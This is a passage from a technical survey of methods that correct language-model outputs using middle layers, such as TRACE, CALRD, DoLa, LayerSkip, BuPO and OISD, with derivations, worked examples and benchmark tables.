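This figure assumes that someone who knows the answer picks the layer. On a two-way question, three independent random guesses include the right answer $1 - (1/2)^3 = 87.5\%$ of the time, and four include it 93.75% of the time. Six of the eight tasks in the paper have two classes. The other two have five and six classes, where it takes 11 and 13 random guesses, respectively, to pass 90%.

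RoBERTa-Large has 23 layers before the last one. Neighbouring layers tend to agree, so they aren't 23 independent guesses, but two useless layers are enough to produce a perfect score. If one layer always outputs "great" and another always outputs "terrible", one of them is right about every film review. The 90.66% is therefore weak evidence that the model had computed the right answer and then lost it.

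The RAEE method itself has to choose a layer without knowing the answer. It does so with a database of labelled examples:

1. Run the model on the labelled examples, and record which layers answer each one correctly and with what probability.
2. For a new input, find the 12 most similar examples.
3. Score each layer by adding up its recorded probabilities for those examples, leaving out any below 0.9 and giving closer examples more weight.
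4. Stop at the layer with the highest score and use its prediction.

With RoBERTa-Large, the average score over the eight tasks rose from 54.1 to 63.4. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 84.6%, whereas correcting 90.66% of the errors would have raised it to 98.5%. On a set of customer reviews, accuracy fell from 79.6% to 68.1%.

Some of the largest gains may have little to do with recovering answers from the layers. On a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, Gemma-7B's accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, although the model stopped after an average of 0.51 of its 28 layers, when it had hardly begun to process the sentence. This is probably because different early layers tend to produce different labels whatever the input. The method would then choose one layer when similar examples are labelled "subjective" and another when they are labelled "objective",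 which amounts to copying their labels.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured how often the right answer is present in a model's middle layers when its output is wrong, controlling for luck. They gave eight models factual questions and looked at cases where the first token of the answer was wrong. They checked whether the right token's highest probability in the middle layers was above that of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same kind. With the logit lens, this was true for 23% to 42% of the failures.

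A probe trained to tell right answers from decoys found the right token in 27% to 31% of the failures. The same kind of probe, trained with randomly chosen answers marked as right, still found it in 10% to 15%. The gap was 14 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. This suggests that the middle layers hold evidence for the right answer in a substantial minority of failures, far fewer than 90%. The probe also only had to pick the right token from a set of decoys, which is easier than picking it from the whole vocabulary.

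Restoring one token may also not be enough. Ruscio and Thompson used the known answers to raise the score of the correct first token to a level typical of the model's successes. This corrected the first token in 83% to 93% of the failures, but the full answer was right in only 31% to 38%.

### How TRACE scores the candidates

*TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels and doesn't always correct in the same direction. The method starts with a question and a list of candidate answers. It runs the model once for each candidate and uses the logit lens to compute the average log-probability of the candidate's tokens at every layer. This produces a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each layer.

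TRACE then measures whether the competition between the candidates changes only in strength or also in kind. It takes the columns from the second half of the model, without the final layer, and subtracts each column's average. If $X$ is the resulting table and $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$, the effective dimension is

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

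Suppose one layer gives Vancouver, Victoria and Surrey scores of (1, 0, −1) after the subtraction, and another gives them (2, 0, −2). The second column is twice the first, so there is only one direction and $d_{\mathrm{eff}} = 1$. If the second layer gives (0, 1, −1) instead, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and $d_{\mathrm{eff}} = 16/10 = 1.6$.

With two candidates, the answer is always 1, because subtracting the average from a column leaves $(a, -a)$, which is always a multiple of $(1, -1)$.

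In practice, the effective dimension mostly separates questions with two candidates from questions with more. TRACE treats an effective dimension above 1.0015 as several directions, and about 95% of TruthfulQA questions are above that threshold.

### Three kinds of correction

If there are several directions, TRACE looks for the most decisive layer. This is the layer with the largest gap between its top two candidates relative to the entropy of its distribution over the candidates. TRACE uses that layer's answer if three conditions hold:

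- The answer differs from the final layer's.
- At some layer in the second half of the model, the gap between the top two candidates is more than about 2.7 times the final layer's gap.
- The entropy of the final layer's distribution over the candidates is above 70% of its maximum.

Otherwise, TRACE leaves the final answer alone. The third condition stops it from changing confident answers, including wrong ones. Confident errors can be common in chat models. *The Alignment Paradox* counts 1,366 factual errors in Mistral-7B and 2,061 in Qwen3-14B where the trained model gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 95%.

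If there is only one direction, the correction depends on a number that TRACE computes from the model's weights, without running any text:

$$I(M) = \frac{\phi_N\,\phi_O}{\phi_K\,\phi_V}.$$

$\phi_N$ is the average size of the weights in the final normalisation. The other three terms measure how much row lengths vary in certain attention matrices: the output matrix halfway through the model ($\phi_O$), the key matrix a fifth of the way through ($\phi_K$), and the value matrix at the earlier depth relative to the later one ($\phi_V$). Ranade interprets a value above 1 as a sign that the late layers amplify earlier evidence, and a lower value as a sign that they drift away from it.

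For models above 1, TRACE computes a second set of scores, $t$, by mixing the final logits with an average of the logits at four depths. It combines these with the final layer's scores, $b$:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,b + \lambda\,t.$$

If the gap between the top two candidates' scores is no larger in $t$ than in $b$, $\lambda$ is 0 and the output doesn't change. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is 1 if the final layer's top candidate has a higher score in $t$ than in $b$, and −1 if it doesn't. A value of 1 replaces $b$ with $t$, while −1 gives $2b - t$, which moves the output away from the scores that include the middle layers.

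This second case is odd because TRACE can reject an answer that both $b$ and $t$ favour. For example, if $b$ is −1.0 for Vancouver and −1.2 for Victoria, and $t$ is −2.0 and −3.0, both favour Vancouver. But $t$ gives Vancouver a lower score than $b$ does, so $\lambda$ is −1. The new scores are 0 for Vancouver and 0.6 for Victoria, and TRACE answers Victoria. With two candidates, a $\lambda$ of −1 can change the answer only when $b$ and $t$ agree on it, so it never restores an answer that $t$ favoured and the final layer rejected.

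For models at or below 1, TRACE falls back on layer 0 if the final layer's best candidate has an average log-probability below −1. Layer 0's prediction uses only the current token, so it cannot take the whole question into account. When this fallback helps, it must be using some difference in wording between right and wrong answers, not recovering an answer the model had worked out.

Ranade supports the split between the two regimes with a theorem. Its first part shows that any weighted sum of $b$ and $t$ with a positive total weight picks the same candidate as $(1-\lambda)b + \lambda t$ for some $\lambda$. Ranade states this for one direction, but the algebra works for any number of directions.

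The second part gives an example in which mixing isn't enough. If $b = (3, 2, 1)$ and $t = (2, 3, 1)$, every mixture has the form $(3-\lambda,\, 2+\lambda,\, 1)$. The third candidate could win only if $\lambda$ were both above 2 and below −1, which is impossible. If a middle layer ranks that candidate first, restoring it takes a different kind of correction, such as using that layer's ranking directly. Experiments are needed to test whether the answers that mixtures cannot reach are right, because the theorem does not establish this.

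### TRACE's results

Ranade tested TRACE on 15 models from eight families, from Gemma-3-1B to GPT-OSS-120B, with the same settings for all. The benchmarks were TruthfulQA and two parts of HaluEval, in which a model chooses between a correct and a hallucinated answer (HaluEval-QA) or summary (HaluEval-Sum). TRACE improved results for all 45 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 12.26 points on MC1 and 8.65 points on a version of MC2. The table shows the averages for each benchmark.

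| Benchmark | Candidates | MC1 before | MC1 with TRACE | MC2-style gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Usually several | 29.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| HaluEval-QA | 2 | 65.5 | 78.5 | 13.3 |
| HaluEval-Sum | 2 | 36.7 | 53.7 | 8.1 |

The HaluEval-Sum gain is less impressive than it looks. Guessing would score 50%, and 13 of the 15 unmodified models scored below that. Some feature of the hallucinated summaries seems to raise their probabilities. Always choosing the summary the model ranked second would score 63.3% on average, compared with TRACE's 53.7%, so a method could gain a lot here by changing many answers, even if it found no evidence of which summary was accurate.

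The TruthfulQA gain is better evidence for going back to a middle layer. When Ranade switched off both corrections for the one-direction case, the average MC1 gain over the three benchmarks was 2.10 points. All of it came from TruthfulQA, which gained about 6.3 points, nearly as much as with the corrections on.

In one TruthfulQA example, all 15 models gave the wrong answer to a question about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake. The right answer, that zodiac signs are not correlated with personality, gained support at an earlier layer in every model, and TRACE restored it in 12 of them. But the decisive layer was sometimes as early as layer 3, even in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. At that depth, the ranking may depend more on common wording than on knowledge.

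The rules for choosing a correction matter a great deal. The table shows what happened when Ranade overrode them.

| Version | Average MC1 gain | Combinations made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Full TRACE | 12.26 | 0 |
| Most decisive layer for every question | −3.08 | 25 |
| One-direction corrections for every question | 9.31 | 9 |
| Mixing in every model, ignoring $I(M)$ | 9.76 | 8 |
| Layer-0 fallback in every model, ignoring $I(M)$ | 4.54 | 0 |

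Ranade used the same settings for every model but also tested alternatives on the same 45 combinations. A cutoff of exactly 1 for the effective dimension made five combinations worse, while a cutoff of 1.0005 avoided this. The mixing depths include 0.2692 and 0.5769, which are 7/26 and 15/26 rounded to four decimal places. Gemma-3-1B has 26 layers and had the largest gains, so Ranade may have developed the settings on that model. The result that no combination got worse therefore needs a test on new questions.

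TRACE also needs a list of candidate answers, because each row of its table requires a candidate. For free text, a model could write several answers and use TRACE to choose between them, but this would help only if one of them was right. TRACE could also treat the most likely next tokens as candidates, but its thresholds come from whole answers, and Ranade tested neither version. Even with a list, TRACE took on average 2.27 times as long as ordinary scoring.

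### Restoring tokens in free text

Methods for free text must determine at each token whether to go back to the overruled answer. Much of this work uses models that take images as well as text, because their later layers can replace what is in the image with what the text makes likely.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM can see?*, introduced such a method, called DeCo. It takes the likeliest tokens at the final layer and finds where in layers 20 to 28 any of them reaches its highest probability. It then adds that layer's logits, $z_A$, to the final ones:

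$$\tilde z = z_L + \alpha \,\max_w q_A(w)\; z_A.$$

In DeCo, the middle layer's influence depends on its confidence. The token used to choose the layer was correct 61.7% of the time, or 71.1% if the search began at layer 15. When LLaVA-1.5 described images, DeCo reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 45.0% to 37.8%, whereas DoLa raised it to 47.8%. With InstructBLIP, DeCo reduced the share from 58.8% to 41.2%, and DoLa reduced it to 48.4%.

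Confidence alone doesn't show that later layers have overruled anything. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, therefore also measure how much of the middle layer's support survives. Their method, CALRD, uses the layer just before the prediction changes most sharply, as measured by the JSD between neighbouring layers. If that layer's top token has probability $q$ there and $p$ at the final layer, the weight on the middle layer's logits is

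$$\lambda = q\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{p}{q}\right)\right) = \max(0,\, q-p).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the drop in the token's probability. In the harmful British Columbia case, Victoria fell from 0.70 to 0.40, so $\lambda$ is 0.30. Mixing the logits with that weight gives Victoria 0.50 and Vancouver 0.40, which corrects the answer.

But the rule treats a good change the same way. Suppose the middle layer gives Vancouver a probability of 0.80 and Victoria 0.10, and the later layers correctly change these to 0.30 and 0.60. The weight is now 0.50, and CALRD makes Vancouver the top answer again, with a probability of 0.59.

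Li, Cheng and colleagues did find a difference between good and bad changes when the image and the text disagreed. In LLaVA-1.6, 85% of wrong answers involved a shift toward the text, while 89% of right answers involved a shift toward the image. Measuring that shift requires knowing which answer the image supports, so CALRD can't use it while generating text.

They tested the method on Conflict-VQA, a set of open-ended questions with misleading text about an image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

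| Model | No correction | DoLa | DeCo | CALRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 39.6 | 32.7 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.0 | 41.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 42.4 | 44.6 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 65.6 | 66.2 | 63.8 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.6 | 76.1 | 75.3 | 77.4 |

CALRD helped all five models, and DoLa helped four of them even though it moves the output in the opposite direction. The two results are compatible if the methods use different layers. DoLa might subtract an early layer that favours common words, while CALRD adds a later one that contains the answer from the image. In LLaVA-1.6, always using the layer three-quarters of the way up lowered CALRD's accuracy from 49.5% to 45.9%, so the choice of layer matters.

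*When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) combines both directions. It subtracts the logits of a middle layer where the wrong answer tends to become fixed, and adds the logits of another layer that may favour the right one. Like DeCo, it gives the added layer more weight when that layer is more confident.

A safer way to set the level of trust is to measure results on labelled questions first. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) does this for prompts that may contain misleading examples or documents. The model stops at the first layer whose confidence passes a threshold. If no layer passes, it answers again without the added context. The model can't exit in its first half, because early layers often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

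The labelled questions determine a threshold at which using the context should add no more than a chosen amount, $\epsilon$, to the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{error with context} - \text{error without context}\big] \le \epsilon.$$

In tests on eight classification tasks and one set of open-ended questions, the average error stayed within the chosen limit. On the open-ended questions, the model dropped the context for 3.0% of misleading passages and 0.9% of helpful ones. When it dropped a misleading passage, the answer without context was better than the early exit's answer 71% of the time. The guarantee applies to the average error over questions like the labelled ones, so the answer to a particular prompt can still be bad.

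## Training a model on the differences between its own layers

DoLa, SLED and CALRD don't change the model's weights, so they have to repeat their corrections for every token. The alternative is to train the model to reduce the disagreement between its layers. Training can move the middle layer toward the final layer or the reverse, and the effect on the model's output depends on which layer moves.

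### Stopping the gradient on one side

Let $p$ be the final layer's distribution and $q$ the middle layer's. A simple loss is the KL divergence between them, $D = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$. For token $i$, its gradients at the middle and final logits are

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_{\ell,i}} = q_i - p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial z_{L,i}} = p_i\left(\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} - D\right).$$

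A stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$, keeps a quantity's value but treats it as a constant during training. The loss $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathrm{sg}(p) \,\|\, q)$ has the same value as before, but its gradient with respect to the final logits is zero, so the final layer is the teacher and the middle layer is the student. Using $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(q))$ instead reverses the roles.

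In the British Columbia example, the middle layer assigns probabilities of 0.60 to Vancouver, 0.15 to Victoria and 0.25 to Surrey. The final layer assigns 0.50 to Vancouver, 0.40 to Victoria and 0.10 to Surrey. The table shows Victoria's probability after one gradient-descent step of size 1 on the logits.

| Stop-gradient on | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| (before the step) | 0.15 | 0.40 |
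| Final layer | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Middle layer | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Without a stop-gradient, the layers move closer together, but the model's output gets worse. The final layer is the better teacher in this example because it is closer to the right answer. If the later layers had instead lowered the probability of the right answer, Victoria, from 0.70 to 0.40, the middle layer would be the better teacher. A step with the stop-gradient on the middle layer would then raise Victoria to 0.55 in the output and correct the answer. DoLa and CALRD differ in the same choice of direction, but choosing a teacher for training has permanent effects.

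The loss is zero whenever the two layers' distributions are identical, even if both favour a wrong answer or give every token the same probability. If training can change both layers' distributions, it therefore needs another loss, based on labels or a reward, to keep the output accurate.

The final layer's prediction can still change under a stop-gradient. The final hidden state includes everything the earlier layers added, so training those layers to improve the middle prediction also changes the input to the later ones. If both layers use the same unembedding matrix, changes to that matrix affect both predictions too. To keep the teacher fixed, developers have to freeze its weights, as the tuned lens does. *ACL* (2026) describes this for BERT, a model that classifies text. The method first trains the model and its last exit, then freezes both and trains only the middle exits.

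### The final layer as teacher

An early version of this arrangement comes from image recognition. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Be Your Own Teacher*, divided networks into sections and put a small classifier after each one. With $q_i$ for an earlier classifier's prediction, $p$ for the deepest one's and $y$ for the correct label, each earlier classifier had the loss

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(q_i, y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q_i, p) + \lambda\,\lVert F_i - F \rVert^2.$$

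The first term (cross-entropy) rewards the correct label, and the second rewards agreement with the deepest classifier. The third makes the classifier's internal features $F_i$ similar to the deepest one's, $F$. The deepest classifier learned from labels alone, but the formula has no stop-gradient, so the second term may also have updated it.

On CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the combined predictions of all the classifiers were more accurate than an ordinary network's by an average of 2.65 points across ten networks. The deepest classifier alone gained 1.96 points.

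Most of that gain came from training every classifier on the labels. The table gives the deepest classifier's accuracy in per cent for the four networks that Zhang, Gao and colleagues also trained this way without a teacher.

| Network | Ordinary training | Labels at every classifier | Labels and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 77.09 | 78.38 | 78.64 |
| ResNet50 | 77.68 | 80.27 | 80.56 |
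| ResNet101 | 77.98 | 81.01 | 81.23 |
| ResNet152 | 79.21 | 81.35 | 81.61 |

Learning from the deepest classifier added only 0.2 to 0.3 points to the final output. The earlier classifiers gained more, up to 1.9 points.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Distilled Self-supervised Representation Learning*, applied the idea to vision transformers without using labels. The methods they started from make two altered copies of an image and train the network to represent both similarly. They added a loss that compares every earlier layer with the final one:

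$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} d\big(u_\ell,\, \mathrm{sg}(v_L)\big).$$

Here $u_\ell$ is layer $\ell$'s representation of one copy, $v_L$ is the final layer's representation of the other, and $d$ is the original method's measure of mismatch. With one of these methods, MoCo v3, a simple classifier trained on the final layer's output improved from 70.0% to 71.5% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The same kind of classifier trained on layer 6's output improved by 34.3 points.

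The new loss has to start with a very low weight. In a separate test, accuracy was 60.5% without the loss, 62.6% when its weight rose gradually, and 60.2% when its weight was constant from the start. This makes sense because the output of an untrained final layer is not a useful training target.

### LayerSkip

Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, trained Llama models to make usable predictions at every layer. Their target is the actual next token $y$, not the final layer's prediction, so no term in the loss compares two layers. With $q_\ell$ for the prediction at layer $\ell$, the loss is

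$$\sum_\ell e_\ell\,\mathrm{CE}(q_\ell, y),$$

where the weights $e_\ell$ are larger for later layers. All layers share the model's own output head. Including every layer at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so only some of the earlier layers contribute at each step, either in rotation or in a gradual sequence.

LayerSkip also uses layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training so that the model depends less on the later ones. If the layers run from 0 to $L-1$, the chance of skipping layer $\ell$ is

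$$p_{\max}\left(2^{\ell/(L-1)} - 1\right).$$

The rate rises from zero at the first layer to $p_{\max}$, usually 0.1 or 0.2, at the last. When training from scratch, the rates also increase over time.

During text generation, the early layers draft several tokens and the remaining layers check them all at once. The model keeps the draft up to the first disagreement, replaces the next token with the full model's choice and starts a new draft. Checking reuses the early-layer calculations from drafting. The procedure made text generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast, but it doesn't correct the final layer's mistakes because it always uses the final layer's prediction when the layers disagree.

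The training greatly improved the middle layers but made the final one somewhat worse. The table compares the original models with versions trained further with LayerSkip. Perplexity is on Wikipedia text, and MMLU scores are percentages.

| Model | Middle-layer perplexity | Final-layer perplexity | Final-layer MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,900 → 8.12 | 4.32 → 4.30 | 46.0 → 43.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 507 → 10.5 | 3.97 → 3.98 | 55.2 → 53.7 |
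| Llama 3 8B | 110,000 → 12.2 | 5.63 → 5.38 | 66.5 → 60.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 218,000 → 22.1 | 8.52 → 8.38 | 31.2 → 24.8 |

All four models scored lower on MMLU, although their final-layer perplexity improved or barely changed. Some of the drop may come from the extra training text, which the original models did not train on. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that the Llama 3 models declined more because their middle layers started out much worse.

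Later methods often combine several teachers. *LEAP* (2026) trains the middle layers of a text-embedding model to match both a separate teacher model and the model's own final layer, with a stop-gradient on the final layer. It reports that distilled models can't exit early without this loss. *SAFE-KD* (2026) trains image classifiers using labels, the final exit and a moving-average teacher, a copy of the model whose weights slowly follow the student's.

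A moving-average teacher is a compromise between a frozen teacher and one that changes at every step. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, studied networks that learn by predicting such a teacher's internal representations. They used an artificial grammar with $v$ symbols per level, $m$ ways to expand each symbol and $L$ levels. Learning the grammar's structure by predicting tokens takes on the order of $vm^{L+1}$ examples, whereas predicting representations takes about $vm^3$, regardless of $L$. But these networks predict the representations of other parts of the input, so the result doesn't show that matching two layers at the same position is equally efficient.

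### Bottom-up Policy Optimization

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy is its distribution over the next token. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, treat each middle layer's readout as a policy too, and train one of them before training the final layer. They define the policy at layer $\ell$ as

$$\pi_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_\ell).$$

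Unlike the logit lens, this method leaves out the final normalisation. The paper also defines separate policies for what the attention and the MLP each add at every layer.

They chose the layer to train by looking at entropy on mathematics problems. In every model they studied, predictions were very uncertain in the early layers and almost certain at the end. Uncertainty fell suddenly in the last three layers of Llama models and gradually in Qwen models.

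To see what each MLP contributes, they decoded its input and output with the unembedding matrix and subtracted the input's entropy from the output's. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the difference was positive in layers 1 to 6, close to zero in layers 7 to 26, and negative in layers 27 to 36. They call these stages exploration, integration and convergence. In the Llama models, the difference was slightly positive in almost every layer and turned negative only in the last one.

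The readout may account for some of this pattern, because without normalisation a longer hidden state gives lower entropy even if it points in the same direction. Tan and colleagues left out normalisation because it made the patterns less stable and harder to interpret.

The training builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The model writes eight answers to each question and gets a reward for each correct one. An answer's advantage, $A$, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are correct, each has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. For each token, training maximises

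$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. This makes tokens from correct answers more likely and tokens from wrong answers less likely, but removes the incentive to change a probability by more than about 20% in one round of updates.

Bottom-up Policy Optimization (BuPO) first calculates $\rho$ from the middle layer's probabilities, for 30 training steps at layer 6 of Qwen3-4B or 20 steps in the other models, and then switches to ordinary GRPO. During the first stage, the model still samples its answers from the final layer, but training updates only the unembedding matrix and the layers up to the chosen one.

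Training makes correct answers generated from the final layer more likely at layer 6, so layer 6 learns to imitate the final layer's correct outputs even though no part of the loss compares the two layers. In a test of the first stage alone, layer 6's hidden states became more similar to the final layer's.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four sets of mathematics problems: AMC23, MATH500, AIME24 and AIME25. The third column of scores is for the best of four standard methods, including GRPO.

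| Model | Before training | GRPO | Best standard method | BuPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.44 | 55.08 | 55.22 | 58.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.49 | 64.23 | 64.23 | 66.36 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 1.68 | 18.58 | 18.58 | 19.59 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 3.75 | 24.11 | 26.43 | 27.79 |

BuPO scored 1.0 to 3.7 points higher than GRPO. On seven other tests of mathematics, reasoning and coding, its average was 1.83 points higher than GRPO's for Qwen3-4B and 0.62 higher for Qwen3-8B. Including the final normalisation in the readout halved Qwen3-4B's gain on the mathematics problems, to 1.7 points.

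It isn't clear that the middle layer's predictions matter much. Tan and colleagues also ran GRPO on Qwen3-4B with a learning rate ten times lower for the layers above layer 6. This scored 58.12, achieving 89% of BuPO's gain without using the middle layer's predictions. On OctoThinker-3B, the same approach scored 17.95, lower than both GRPO and BuPO, so the middle layer may contribute more there. But in the two OctoThinker models, which are based on Llama, BuPO trained the next-to-last layer rather than a middle one.

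The choice of layer made little difference in Qwen3-4B, where layers 6, 26 and 35 all scored around 58. But in Qwen3-8B, layer 21 scored 53.56 and layer 35 scored 60.66, both below GRPO's score.

Training the middle layer for too long badly damaged the model. On Qwen3-4B, extending the first stage from 30 steps to 50 lowered the average score from 58.51 to 42.11, below its score before this training began, and 70 steps lowered it to 9.89. In the test of the first stage alone, layer 6's predictions drifted away from those of the later layers as training continued, and the full model's perplexity got worse. The later layers had learned to work with the original hidden states, and this stage didn't update those layers.

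### Adding a loss between layers

Liu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *OISD*, keep training the final layer with GRPO throughout and add a loss that compares it with a middle layer:

$$A\,\cdot\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(q,\, \mathrm{sg}(p)\big).$$

The middle layer moves toward the final one if an answer was better than the group's average ($A$ is positive) and away from it if the answer was worse ($A$ is negative). Because the JSD is bounded, pushing the layers further apart can't lower the loss indefinitely. A second loss does the same for attention patterns.

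The training signal comes partly from outside the model, because computing the advantage requires knowing which answers are correct. But the method needs no separate teacher or worked solutions.

OISD raised Qwen3-4B's average on the same mathematics problems to 64.75, compared with 55.08 for GRPO and 58.51 for BuPO. Over three training runs, the average was 64.40 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage over BuPO was 2.3 points for OctoThinker-8B, but less than 0.4 points for Qwen3-8B and OctoThinker-3B.

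Both parts of the loss helped. Qwen3-4B scored 61.67 with only the loss on predictions and 63.08 with only the loss on attention. In tests outside mathematics, OISD beat GRPO by 3.28 points on science questions from MMLU and by 0.50 points, or one extra correct answer, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

The table shows how the choice of student layer affected Qwen3-4B's average in mathematics.

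| Student layer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 55.08 |
| 6 | 64.75 |
| 26 | 63.11 |
| 35 | 65.29 |
| 6, 26 and 35 together | 64.08 |

Layer 35 did best, although it is next to last and should have the least to learn from the final layer. The gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on closing a large gap. The extra loss might help in some other way, for example by changing how strongly each answer affects the shared weights.

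### Training the final layer on a corrected prediction

None of these methods trains the final layer on a prediction corrected by comparing layers. A developer could train it to match a corrected distribution $t$, such as DoLa's output or SLED's target. The loss would be $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathrm{sg}(t) \,\|\, p)$, whose gradient at the final logits is $p - t$. SLED takes a step along the same gradient, but only on the logits for the current token. Training would build the correction into the weights, so the model could use it without extra calculation.

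Little seems to have been published on this approach. The correction compounds if training is repeated, a problem that correcting tokens during generation avoids. For plausible tokens, DoLa's output is proportional to $p/q$, where $p$ is the final layer's probability and $q$ is the middle layer's. Once the final layer has learned this output, subtracting the same middle layer's log-probabilities again gives $p/q^2$, and another round gives $p/q^3$.

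Suppose the middle layer gives Vancouver, Victoria and Surrey probabilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, and the final layer gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The first round of training raises the probability of Vancouver, the wrong answer, to 0.61. After the third round, the model answers Surrey with a probability of about 0.6, because the middle layer gave it the lowest probability of the three. Computing the target with a frozen copy of the original model would stop this build-up, but the model would still learn the first mistake.

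The closest published method is probably *LoOPSD* (2026), which trains a model to match the final predictions of a teacher, the same model with some of its layers repeated. Repeating layers gives the teacher more steps of computation, whereas Gera and colleagues had suggested that contrasting layers might imitate a deeper model. *LoOPSD* applies no training loss to the middle layers.

*LoOPSD* also used the logit lens to compare Qwen3-4B before and after training on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems. Accuracy stayed about the same in the early layers and rose in the later ones, and it rose more after three rounds of training than after one. Changing the final layer's target can therefore also change what the layers before it predict.

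There also seems to be little work that uses the size of a disagreement as a reward. A model could easily earn such a reward without answering correctly. It could make both layers give the same wrong answer if rewarded for agreement, or make its middle layers worse if rewarded for disagreement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues base ActLCD's rewards on labels instead.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) uses layers in reinforcement learning for a different purpose, to decide where a model should try alternative lines of reasoning. After each step in a solution, it uses the logit lens to measure how likely every layer considers the answer the model eventually gave. With $b_t^{(\ell)}$ for that answer's log-probability at layer $\ell$ after step $t$, the shift is

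$$s_t = \sqrt{\sum_\ell \big(b_t^{(\ell)} - b_{t-1}^{(\ell)}\big)^2}.$$

If a step changes the log-probabilities at three layers from −6, −4 and −3 to −6, −2 and −1, the shift is 2.83. A large shift marks a place to branch. The shift measures how much the layers' log-probabilities change from one step to the next, not how far a middle layer is from the final one.

### Does training remove the signal?

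Corrections during generation depend on a difference between the layers, and training a middle layer to match the final one reduces it. The table shows the probability of "Victoria" after two kinds of correction, as the middle layer moves toward an unchanged final layer. The contrast column is for the case where the later layers moved toward "Victoria", and the average column is for the case where they moved away.

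| Share of the gap closed | Contrast | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.42 (answer: Vancouver) |
| All | 0.33 (three-way tie) | 0.40 (answer: Vancouver) |

When the layers' predictions match exactly, averaging them changes nothing, but DoLa's contrast gives every plausible token a score of zero, which erases the final layer's ranking of those tokens.

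However, some training could make the contrast more useful. Yu and colleagues found that the prediction DoLa subtracts can be almost uniform. LayerSkip training lowered the middle-layer perplexity of Llama 3 8B from about 110,000 to 12.2, compared with 5.38 for the final layer. This makes the middle layer a weaker but competent language model, much like the small model in Li and colleagues' original method. Subtracting its predictions might help where subtracting those of the layer without this training did almost nothing.

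The training target also matters for methods that revert to a middle layer's prediction. If the middle layer favours Victoria and the final layer wrongly favours Vancouver, training the middle layer to match the final layer trains it to make the same mistake. Training both layers on the correct next token, as LayerSkip does, would instead raise the probability the middle layer gives to Victoria.

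OISD trains the layers to agree on good answers and to disagree on bad ones. If this carried over to new questions, disagreement would be a better warning of an error after training than before. In one reasoning example from Liu and colleagues, layer 6 agrees with the final layer on more of the important tokens after OISD than after GRPO. One example can't show whether disagreement has become a better warning, and it gives no evidence on whether a correction would still work.

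Middle layers can also lose information that the final layer doesn't need. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Speech Recognition with Intermediate Layer Supervision*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained layer 4 of a 12-layer speech model on the same targets as the last layer. This reduced the word error rate on difficult recordings from 13.2% to 10.1% when the model was fine-tuned on 100 hours of transcribed speech. But the model did poorly on tasks that involve recognising the speaker, for which such models usually rely on their lower layers.

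A direct test would apply DoLa or CALRD to the same language model before and after training its middle layers, but published results of this kind are hard to find.

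## How the corrections hold up across models and tests

Other teams have tried DoLa and SLED on models and tests beyond those in the original papers. Their results range from clear gains to a loss of 24 points. Some of the largest losses came from how a team set up the test.

### DoLa with every layer as a candidate

When Zhang and colleagues introduced SLED, they compared it with DoLa on 14 models. DoLa lowered accuracy on FACTOR's Wiki questions for 11 of the models. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for six of the 14.

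| Model | Greedy | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B base | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B base | 72.8 | 61.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 78.7 | 77.6 |
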